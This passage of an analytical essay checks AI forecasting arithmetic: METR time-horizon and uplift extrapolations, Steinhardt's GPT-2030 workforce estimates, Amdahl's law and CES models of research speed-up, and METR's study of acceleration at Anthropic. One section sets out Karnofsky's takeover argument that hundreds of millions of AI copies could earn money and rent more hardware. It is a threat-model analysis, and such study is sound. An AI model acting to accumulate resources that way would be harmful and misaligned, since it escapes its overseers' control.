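Kokotajlo called this description somewhat accurate, though he thought it undersold the modelling. The team first set the story in 2027 because his median was then 2027. He had based that estimate on arguments about training AI agents and a crude early version of one of the timeline methods. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but the team kept the story in 2027 because rewriting it would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications. He said they would have rewritten it if the model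 had made 2027 look implausible.

A check like this supports the scenario only if it could have failed. The superexponential curve would have allowed a date in the late 2020s from almost any starting point, so passing that part of the check adds very little support. The exponential part was a stronger test, because a much shorter starting horizon or a slower trend would have moved its dates far beyond 2027.

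Passing the check shows that 2027 was compatible with assumptions the team found reasonable, but the claim that 2027 was likely rests mainly on the team's judgment. The compute forecast's results, by contrast, went directly into the story, according to Kokotajlo, so a mistake in the forecast would have become a mistake in the story.

### Why GPT-2030 might arrive before 2030

It was Kokotajlo who objected, about two years before AI 2027, that earlier models would speed up research enough to bring GPT-2030's abilities forward.

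A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose that at the start of 2023, GPT-2030 is seven years away at the usual pace of research. AI gives no help until the end of 2026, then makes progress 1.25 times as fast in 2027, 1.5 times in 2028 and twice as fast in 2029. By the end of 2028, researchers have made 4 + 1.25 + 1.5 = 6.75 years of progress. The last quarter of a year takes six and a half weeks at double speed, so the model arrives in mid-February 2029, more than ten months early. The gain is modest because the large speed-ups come when most of the work is done.

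The objection is weaker if the trend already includes some help from AI. It has some force against Steinhardt, because his trends came mostly from years when AI gave researchers little help. METR's trend since 2024 covers a period when researchers were already using AI to write code, so adding a separate speed-up to that trend may count the same help twice.

A model in which AI speeds up research in the future also implies how much AI has sped it up already. When titotal ran AI 2027's timeline model backwards, the model implied that progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster.

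### Extrapolating uplift and revenue instead

Forecasters can also extrapolate the speed-up itself. *Labour uplift* is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. Lifland and colleagues now prefer extrapolating coding uplift, the version for programmers, to extrapolating the time horizon. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

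The advantage of this method is that the required level is less uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's full model, it is 32 instead of 20, which adds only about three and a half months. The present level is harder to establish. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the average was 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. Uplift is also getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

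Revenue is the third measure Lifland and colleagues use. Unlike a fixed set of tasks, it has no ceiling, but it also depends on prices and competition. Even with all three measures in the same model, the forecasters disagree. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to October 2070. These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

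### What a sound extrapolation needs

A curve should predict data the forecaster did not use to fit it, preferably about as far ahead as the scenario is set. Epoch's main test covered six months. Even the fastest trend puts the month-long model 11 months after Opus 4.6, so success in Epoch's test only partly supports that date.

The conclusion should also hold when a different curve is fitted to the same data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that four curves fit METR's newer data about equally well. One was exponential, two grew faster, and one levelled off and almost never reached a time horizon of one month. METR's Thomas Kwa objected that results going back to GPT-2 would probably rule out some of these curves. The re-analysis then added the older models, and the four curves still scored about the same, although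 all of the smooth curves fit a bend in the older data poorly.

An extrapolation is less reliable the further it extends relative to the period of data behind it. Lifland's original requirement of ten years of work is 10.7 doublings from 12 hours. At the rate since 2024, those doublings would take 31 months, but METR had only about two years of data for that rate. At the rate since 2019, they would take almost six years, and the data covered seven. The slower trend is better supported, though it may no longer describe how labs make progress.

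A forecaster therefore also needs a reason to expect the trend to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Labs could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

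We can't yet tell from the data whether that has happened. A chart by Dror Poleg, with results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's January figure of 131 days. But a recent slowdown would barely change a three-year average, and METR's results are too noisy to reveal one over a few months. As *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes, the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the two models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was clearly better.

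Finally, the measure has to work at the level the scenario requires. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, and none of its tasks takes more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have times measured from people who completed them, and the rest are estimated. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, so almost all of the 3.8 doublings between Opus 4.6 and the month-long model are beyond what METR can currently measure reliably.

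## Converting the model into a workforce

Once a scenario has a model and a date, it needs an estimate of how much work the model can do. Most estimates start from the fact that a company can run a newly trained model on the same computers it used to train it. The *training overhang* is the amount of work the model could do if the company used as much computing power to run it as it used to train it.

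Writers often express this work in *human-equivalent years*. One human-equivalent year is the amount of model output that matches a year of human thinking or working, at a stated conversion rate. Steinhardt's figure of more than a million years of work for GPT-2030 uses this unit, and he published enough of his calculations for readers to check it.

### From GPT-3 to 1.8 million years

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt started with GPT-3 and scaled up:

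1. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations. A forward pass, the computation that produces one token (a word or part of a word), takes 3.5 × 10^11. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10^11 tokens.
2. Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. At that rate, 9 × 10^11 tokens take about 3,400 years.
3. He projected 33,000 times as much training compute for GPT-2030. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, the cost of running the model grows only with the square root of training compute. The overhang therefore grows about 180-fold, to 620,000 years.
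4. GPT-3 was four times as large as the ideal for its budget. An ideal model would have been four times cheaper to run, which raises the total to 2.5 million years.
5. Developers may run short of text to train on, so he replaced the 180-fold growth with a guess of 100-fold, within a range of 12 to 200. He gave the result as 1.8 million years.

The last step doesn't quite work, because multiplying 3,400 years by 4 and by 100 gives 1.36 million, about a quarter less than the 1.8 million he reported. The missing factor is close to 4/3, his number of tokens per word. He may have treated each forward pass as a whole word, which would make GPT-3's overhang about 4,500 years and GPT-2030's 1.8 million, but this is only a guess.

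The gap is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million years. That range covers only the middle half of his probability distribution, and he thought it was probably too narrow.

Training on one token takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the overhang in tokens is about three times the size of the training data. An overhang of 1.8 million years therefore implies training on roughly 160 trillion tokens. The figure could be lower if developers use much of the compute budget to generate synthetic data. Steinhardt considered a method that generates 32 chains of reasoning for each problem and trains on about five of them, which raises the compute for each training update from 3 forward passes to 8.4.

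### A budget is not a rate

Steinhardt also claimed that GPT-2030 could do its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, because it would run at five times human speed. But he estimated in the same post that the training cluster could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. In 2.4 months, a fifth of a year, those copies would do 0.3 million years of work. Finishing all 1.8 million in that time would need six times as much hardware.

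Treating a fixed amount of computing as a rate of work is a mistake. Faster copies use up that amount sooner, but each needs more hardware while it runs. A cluster that can run 1.5 million copies at human speed can run 300,000 at five times human speed, with the same total output.

To get a rate from the overhang, we need to know how long training took:

copies at human speed = training overhang in years / length of the training run in years

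Steinhardt assumed that training would take at most 1.2 years, and 1.8 million years of work divided by 1.2 years is 1.5 million years of work per year. If the company trained GPT-2030 in 2.4 months instead, it would need a cluster six times as large, and that cluster could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. In general, a company needs as long to use up the training overhang as it took to train the model, unless it gets more hardware.

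A company might well obtain more compute to run more copies of its model. Steinhardt thought that a company with strong reasons to do this could run about ten times as many. But a scenario that relies on this needs to include where the extra chips come from and how long they take to arrive.

### Trading copies for speed

The second derived claim had a larger error. Steinhardt originally wrote that GPT-2030 could run at 125 times human speed, so that 360,000 copies could each do a year of work in three days.

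The 125 comes from a rule he derived in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* Producing a token takes a long series of matrix multiplications, and a cluster can split each one into blocks and give each block to a different chip. Suppose the blocks become k times smaller along each side, and the cluster handles k times fewer requests at once. Each chip then does k³ times less arithmetic per step, but at only 1/k of its previous efficiency, because it spends more time waiting for data. Each step is therefore k² times shorter, while the cluster's total output falls by a factor of k.

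With k = 5, the model runs 25 times faster, going from 5 to 125 times human speed, but total output falls to a fifth. Since each copy does 25 times as much work, the number of copies has to fall by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400. Steinhardt had divided by 5 instead. Tom Davidson, who had built his own model of AI takeoff, noticed that this implicitly added compute. Steinhardt said he had fixed the sentence after a commenter passed on Davidson's point, but the Alignment Forum version still has the old number.

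Even 14,400 copies require a cluster six times the size of the training cluster. The training cluster could run 2,400 copies, 1/150 of the number originally claimed.

The rule is also optimistic in practice because it ignores latency, the fixed delay before a chip starts an operation or receives a message. Steinhardt noted that latency would eventually limit the speed. Epoch AI agrees in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that without latency, a company could keep quadrupling a model's speed each time it doubled the cost per token. But Epoch found that latency already limits speed, and that this largely explains why companies don't run models much faster. Steinhardt put memory and network latency at one or two microseconds, while Epoch gives a minimum of 30 microseconds for a common operation in which the chips in a machine combine their results.

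SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA*, from a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes a configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. By Steinhardt's rule, a tenfold speed-up should have cut output about threefold, but output fell about thirtyfold. The number of users each chip could serve at once fell from about 236 to less than one. Better software may improve on this, but for now a scenario shouldn't assume that Steinhardt's rule holds at high speeds.

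Steinhardt's forecast of speed has held up better, and may have been too low. By his conversion, 25 tokens a second is 3 times human speed and 260 is 31 times. He forecast 5 times human speed for 2030, with a range from 0.5 to 20. One of his commenters reported that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release, or 6 times human speed, though it later slowed to 1,200. These comparisons don't settle whether his forecast was too low, because GPT-2030 would be much larger than GPT-3 and larger models are slower. According to Epoch AI, speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model 100 times as large would run at about a tenth of the speed on the same chips.

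### How many people is that?

Rose Hadshar tried to make Steinhardt's numbers easier to picture in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (2024). She calculated that doing 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take around 40 million people. That number may look wrong, since 1.8 million copies working at five times human speed should match 9 million people.

The difference comes from two meanings of "year". A copy of the model can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, whereas Hadshar assumed a person works 2,000. One year of round-the-clock thinking is therefore about 4.4 working years, so 9 million people working nonstop would do as much work as about 40 million working ordinary hours.

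Hadshar concluded that GPT-2030 would do more work than all of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers combined. On the original training cluster, though, 1.5 million copies would match only 6.6 million workers, or about a fifth of that number. That is still a huge workforce for one company, but exceeding the whole profession would require hardware beyond that cluster.

The number of human workers in the comparison can matter even more. Steinhardt thought GPT-2030 could produce ten or more times the annual output of mathematicians every few days, and noted that the United States has only about 3,000 of them. In three days, 1.5 million copies do about 54,000 working years of thinking, which is 18 years of work for 3,000 people. So the claim still holds after the hardware correction, if those 3,000 are the right comparison.

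Hadshar assumed far more mathematicians. She calculated that together they do just over 400 round-the-clock years of work a day, which implies about 640,000 people. GPT-2030 would do about one month of that group's work in three days. She took the first estimates she found online, so 640,000 may far exceed the number of people who prove new theorems. Still, the difference between 18 years and one month of mathematics here comes entirely from who counts as a mathematician.

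### 2,500 years of learning in a day

Steinhardt also argued that GPT-2030 could learn extremely fast, because its copies could share what they learn. Each copy would calculate how its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) should change in response to its own experience. A central server would average these changes and apply the result to every copy. He expected this to lose little efficiency even with a million copies, since developers already train models on millions of examples at a time.

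A million copies that each learn for one day together get a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500. He chose a million as a conservative figure, since the training cluster could run 1.5 million copies. He also reached a million from ChatGPT's usage. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023. If each requested a few minutes' worth of text, ChatGPT produced about 50,000 person-days of text a day, and twenty times as much use would bring that to a million.

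This figure is a rate, so it avoids the budget error and helps to expose it. Doing 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months is about 25,000 years of work a day. The model would then be working ten times as much as it learns, which is hardly possible if both figures are for full use of the same hardware.

The weakness is the assumption that a model learns as much from a year of experience as a person does. A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that a person who studies for years looks for gaps in their knowledge and follows one problem in depth, while a chatbot learns from whatever its users ask, which is mostly for things it already does well. A commenter on Hadshar's post estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, about a twentieth of the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and added that people learn languages and mathematics from far fewer examples.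 If GPT-2030 is similarly inefficient, it will learn much less from a year of experience than a person does.

The same commenter thought that extra copies would stop helping once learning depended on thoughts that have to follow one another. If a million copies each spend a day on a problem, they do 2,700 years of work in total, but none of them builds on more than a day's work. Sharing updates lets them start the next day from a better position, but they still get only 365 days of sequential work in a year. The 2,500 years of experience the copies collect are therefore a poor guide to how much the model improves.

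### Why other estimates are so much higher

Other writers assume far larger workforces than Steinhardt did. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His figures were 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for each copy, which gives 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year.

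Karnofsky's figure is 176 times Steinhardt's 1.8 million. Karnofsky assumed 100 times as much training compute, and Steinhardt's numbers imply that each copy needs about 1.8 times as much compute to run as Karnofsky's does. Together, these account for the whole difference.

The more interesting disagreement is about how the overhang changes as training compute grows. Steinhardt expected developers to use part of the added compute to train a larger model, which takes more compute to run. Under his square-root rule, 100 times as much training compute gives only ten times the overhang, or 18 million years. Karnofsky took both of his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which separately estimated the compute needed to train and to run advanced AI. For running compute, he chose a tenth of the report's central estimate.

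Karnofsky's argument needs an AI population comparable in size to the world's human population, and he estimated that several hundred million AIs would equal 5 to 10 percent of the working-age population. Accounting for copies that work around the clock would more than quadruple that share. With Steinhardt's figure of 18 million, the share would be under half a percent before that adjustment, and the argument would depend much more on Karnofsky's next step, in which the AIs earn money and rent more hardware.

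AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has fewer copies than Steinhardt's calculation, but they are much faster. It projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on only 6 percent of its compute. The estimates differ partly because that 6 percent is a share of all the company's compute, including what it has added since training. AI 2027 also projects large gains in algorithmic efficiency by then, which reduce the compute each copy needs and which Steinhardt's calculation doesn't include.

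Those gains make it hard to use the million copies as evidence for a fast takeoff. In the scenario, AI systems already do much of the company's research by late 2027, so the workforce is efficient partly because of the acceleration it is supposed to cause.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also makes the overhang argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it", and that the model would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The table converts each estimate into a rate.

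| Estimate | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Human-equivalent years of work per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2030 on its training cluster | 1.5 million | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Cold Takes | About 317 million | 1 | About 317 million, if training took a year |
| AI 2027, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 50 million |
| Amodei | Millions | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 million for every million copies |

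Amodei's row assumes all the copies run at the higher speed at once. If the millions refer to copies at ordinary speed, the total is 10 to 100 times lower.

The conversion rates differ too. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a human thinks at 600 words a minute, while Steinhardt uses 380. At his rate, the superintelligent copies run at 79 times human speed, and the 50 million becomes 79 million.

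Some writers simply assume a workforce. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* starts with 10 million "digital workers" and reaches about 270 million a year later, tripling the number three times by fitting three years of progress into one. The 270 million depends on that rate of progress as well as on the initial 10 million, so anyone who doubts it can check both.

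### Varying the inputs

A single number such as 1.8 million doesn't show which inputs matter most, so the next table starts from the recalculated 1.36 million years and changes one input at a time, using alternatives that Steinhardt mentioned.

| Input | Central value | Alternative | Training overhang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 10^28 operations | 5.1 × 10^26 | 0.31 million years |
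| | | 3.0 × 10^30 | 24 million years |
| Growth in overhang since GPT-3, apart from the factor of 4 | 100-fold | 12-fold | 0.16 million years |
| | | 200-fold | 2.7 million years |
| Speed of human thought | 380 words a minute | 4,200 | 0.12 million years |
| | | 160 | 3.2 million years |
| Tokens per word | 1.33 | 2 | 0.91 million years |

Training compute is the input with the widest range, a factor of almost 6,000, although taking the square root reduces this to a factor of 77. People can already follow how training compute is changing, and they will be able to check it by 2030.

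Future data about AI won't show which measure of human thinking speed is the right one to use. People think in flashes of words, at about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if those flashes are expanded into full sentences. The third row's other value, 160, is the speed of normal speech. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the figures he found, including reading and listening speeds, were between 300 and 400. That is reasonable, but a model usually writes in full sentences, and comparing those with fully expanded human thoughts gives an answer 11 times lower.

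### What a token is worth

Even a perfect count of tokens would not measure how much useful work a model does. Steinhardt doubted that a model's words could be equated with a person's, partly because models are verbose. But he also noted that the comparison can favour the model, since some of its words are finished code or well-referenced arguments, which people produce slowly.

His own estimates for earlier models show how misleading token counts can be. He guessed that GPT-4's training overhang was about 130,000 human-equivalent years. If those years were worth as much as human ones, OpenAI could have got more than half a million working years of research from GPT-4 for the cost of training it. Nothing like that happened, because GPT-4 could not do most of what a researcher does, however many tokens it produced.

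A better conversion starts from finished tasks. Suppose a model uses 100,000 tokens to attempt a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and succeeds half the time. It needs an average of 200,000 tokens for each hour of useful work, assuming it takes no extra work to tell which attempts succeeded. Steinhardt equates an hour of human thought with only 30,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, the training cluster's 1.5 million copies would be worth about 225,000 people working around the clock. If the model needed only 10,000 tokens and always succeeded, they would be worth 4.5 million. The result depends on the kind of task, so a scenario should use tasks like the ones the model would do in it.

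The need for human steering also limits how many copies a company can use. If 1.5 million copies running at human speed each need direction every three days, people have to answer 500,000 requests a day. At an assumed ten minutes per request, that takes more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. A company with 1,000 people available to answer them could keep only about a tenth of the copies busy on such work, and buying more chips would not increase that number.

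## Converting AI labour into faster AI research

A large AI workforce may have to wait for chips to run experiments, as well as for human steering. Training runs also take time, however many researchers there are. A company with a hundred times as much labour will therefore usually make much less than a hundred times as much progress.

The simplest way to calculate the shortfall is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that run on several processors at once. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up of the whole is:

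S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 percent of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 days don't change, so the project takes 10.9 days and S is 9.2. Even if AI did that 90 percent instantly, S could not exceed 10.

The company would gain more if AI could do some of the remaining work. If AI did half of those ten days of work at the same speed, S would rise to 16.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into a model of AI research. In that model, better technology increases the research that AI does per unit of compute (efficiency) and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do (capability).

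Amdahl's law assumes the mix of work stays the same. But if code became almost free, a company could change how it does research, for example by testing ideas more thoroughly before using compute on them. To allow for this, economists use a formula in which one input can partly replace another.

### How well labour can replace compute

The formula is the *CES production function*, where CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". With labour L and compute K, research output is:

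Y = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a sets how much labour matters relative to compute, and the elasticity σ sets how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a × K^(1−a).

The table shows how much output rises when labour increases and compute does not, with equal weights (a = 0.5).

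| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

For a hundredfold increase in labour, an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 0.5 gives a very different answer from 0.9, while 0.9 and 1 give similar answers. People often ask whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because output has a ceiling only below 1. Calling compute and labour "complements" means only that the elasticity is below 1, so readers also need its approximate value to judge how much the extra labour would help.

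The result also depends on the weight given to cognitive labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas function for research in general and sets this weight at 0.7, because labour makes up about 70 percent of US spending on research and development. A hundredfold increase in labour then raises research input 25-fold. By the same reasoning, the weight would be 0.3 for a company that spent 70 percent of its research budget on compute, and a hundredfold increase in labour would raise its research input 4-fold.

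### The same data, two elasticities

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in frontier AI research. Its baseline model suggests that the two are strong substitutes, so a company with enough AI researchers could speed up its research without more chips. Its alternative model gives an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

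The alternative model allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. An example with invented numbers shows why this makes such a large difference. Suppose the price of compute relative to researchers' wages halves over a few years, and labs respond by buying four times as much compute per researcher. This response implies an elasticity of 2 (log 4 / log 2).

Now suppose that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, and that these take four times as much compute to train as before. Each researcher can still run only as many experiments as before. The price of an experiment relative to wages has doubled, since each experiment needs four times as much compute at half the price. Labs have kept the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher price, which implies an elasticity of 0.

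The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model nearly always works on a large one, the baseline is closer to the truth. Labs could settle much of this by checking their own records for how often small-scale results held up at full scale and how much compute went to experiments of each size. Outsiders have only rough figures for research compute and wages, and Whitfill and Wu say this limits their analysis.

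A more direct test would randomly give some research teams extra compute and others extra labour, then compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate the elasticity with randomised trials. Until someone runs such trials, anyone who bases a scenario on one of their two results is choosing the result that suits the scenario.

### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assigns a research speed-up to each of its milestones. AI research goes 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 times with a full superintelligence.

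In 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman called this a bet against Amdahl's law. He argued that building a frontier model involves many kinds of work, and that AI will get better at some of them sooner than others. In one of his examples, AI research has 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes superhuman at 190 of them but helps little with the other ten. Those ten account for at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, research can go 250 times as fast only if at most 0.4 percent of the work stays at its old pace, and 2,000 times as fast only if at most 0.05 percent does.

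Lifland replied that the forecast already accounts for bottlenecks. He said its speed-ups are meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers now do to make AI better at AI research, though he would treat data collection separately. He also expected AI's skills to be less uneven than Newman did.

Lifland largely relied on reasons given by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt pointed out that a SAR is by definition better than the best human researchers, so no hard-to-automate activities remain. He compared this with pure mathematics, which needs hardly any compute. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed, he would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also consists of many activities, but the copies could do all of them.

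Newman accepted that his argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but he still thought people underestimate how broad the work is. He asked whether an AI would have to be an excellent creative writer to improve the writing of its successors. Greenblatt doubted it, since human researchers don't have to be.

The reply works for SAR, but the broader the definition, the harder a SAR is to build, so Newman's objection becomes a reason to expect one later. Greenblatt acknowledged that Newman's original point still applies to the superhuman coder. Making coding instantaneous, with nothing else changed, would make research 5 times as fast only if coding had been 80 percent of the work.

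Greenblatt agreed that compute could be a serious bottleneck even after AI can do all of the work, but argued that better researchers waste less of it. He guessed that the median employee at an AI company is about ten times worse at using compute than the best one. An AI that was better than the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would use compute 100 times as well as that employee.

In the CES function, this raises the effective amount of compute as well as labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour alone doubles output, but output rises 18-fold if each experiment also becomes ten times as informative. Someone can therefore expect a large speed-up without believing that labour easily replaces compute, but only if they believe that choosing experiments well brings very large gains. Greenblatt's figures are guesses extrapolated far beyond the human range.

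### The slow corporations

In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland asked people to imagine three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Their ability | Time available | H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SlowCorp | 800 | Median at a frontier AI company | 1 week | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Similar to frontier AI companies now | 1 year | 10 million |
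| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | World's 100 best | 50 years | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They experience 50 years of work in one calendar year, but the chips seem 50 times slower to them. For them, having 10 million chips for a year is therefore like having 200,000 for 50 years.

The argument starts from the premise that SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp, even with the same amount of compute. SlowCorp's staff have only one week to think of ideas, run experiments and learn from the results. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp.

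They then assume that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp helps about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. The increase in working time is the same, and the increase in staff is ten times larger. AutomatedCorp should therefore make at least about ten times as much progress as NormalCorp.

The first premise is persuasive. Most people who have worked on a research project would agree that a week isn't enough, even with a vast number of chips. The assumption of symmetry is much weaker, and the CES function shows why. Ignoring ability, SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, SlowCorp would produce less than 1 percent of NormalCorp's output, but AutomatedCorp would produce only twice as much as NormalCorp. Someone can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be crippled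 and still expect AutomatedCorp to gain little.

Greenblatt and Lifland challenge anyone who thinks the benefits of more labour run out just above the amount companies have today to explain why they would run out there. One possible reason is that companies choose how many researchers to hire and how many chips to buy. A company with far too few researchers for its chips would hire more until neither was much scarcer than the other, so it's no coincidence if labour and compute are roughly in balance.

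This only partly explains it, because companies can choose how many researchers to hire but not how fast people think. Nobody has been able to hire researchers who think 50 times as fast, so we don't know that they would be of little use.

Equal compute totals also don't show how long individual experiments take. A training run that lasts a month would feel like more than four years to AutomatedCorp's researchers. They could work on other things while they waited, but they couldn't build on the result. The thought experiment therefore most strongly supports a large speed-up in research that can use many short experiments.

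### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far of how much AI speeds up a real AI company. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, compute and unreleased models. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

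METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR estimated that the current pace of progress on well-specified tasks is about 2 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

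METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The *AI-attributable speed-up* is how many times faster overall AI progress runs because researchers use AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the AI-attributable speed-up is about 1.8.

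Anthropic's researchers still mostly use AI as an assistant. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) quotes one of them as saying that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

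Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That may well be true, but without that evidence outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the questions that matter most, such as the share due to AI.

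The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the index result. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs often bring a one-off jump in ability. When he treated this jump separately, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had already suggested that a larger model might have delivered future abilities earlier without changing the long-term rate of progress. As evidence, he noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use.

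Unreleased models are evidence against the view that there was only a jump. METR's data included three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump, but that the unreleased models rule it out. They don't rule out Ord's figure of 1.4, which represents a jump plus a moderate acceleration and is within METR's overall range.

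Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR didn't rely mainly on the test scores. According to 80,000 Hours, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when people compare its models with those of other companies. Anthropic may have been catching up after an unusually slow period, which would make its later pace look more impressive. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

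Anthropic's account changed over the same months. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz reports that the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

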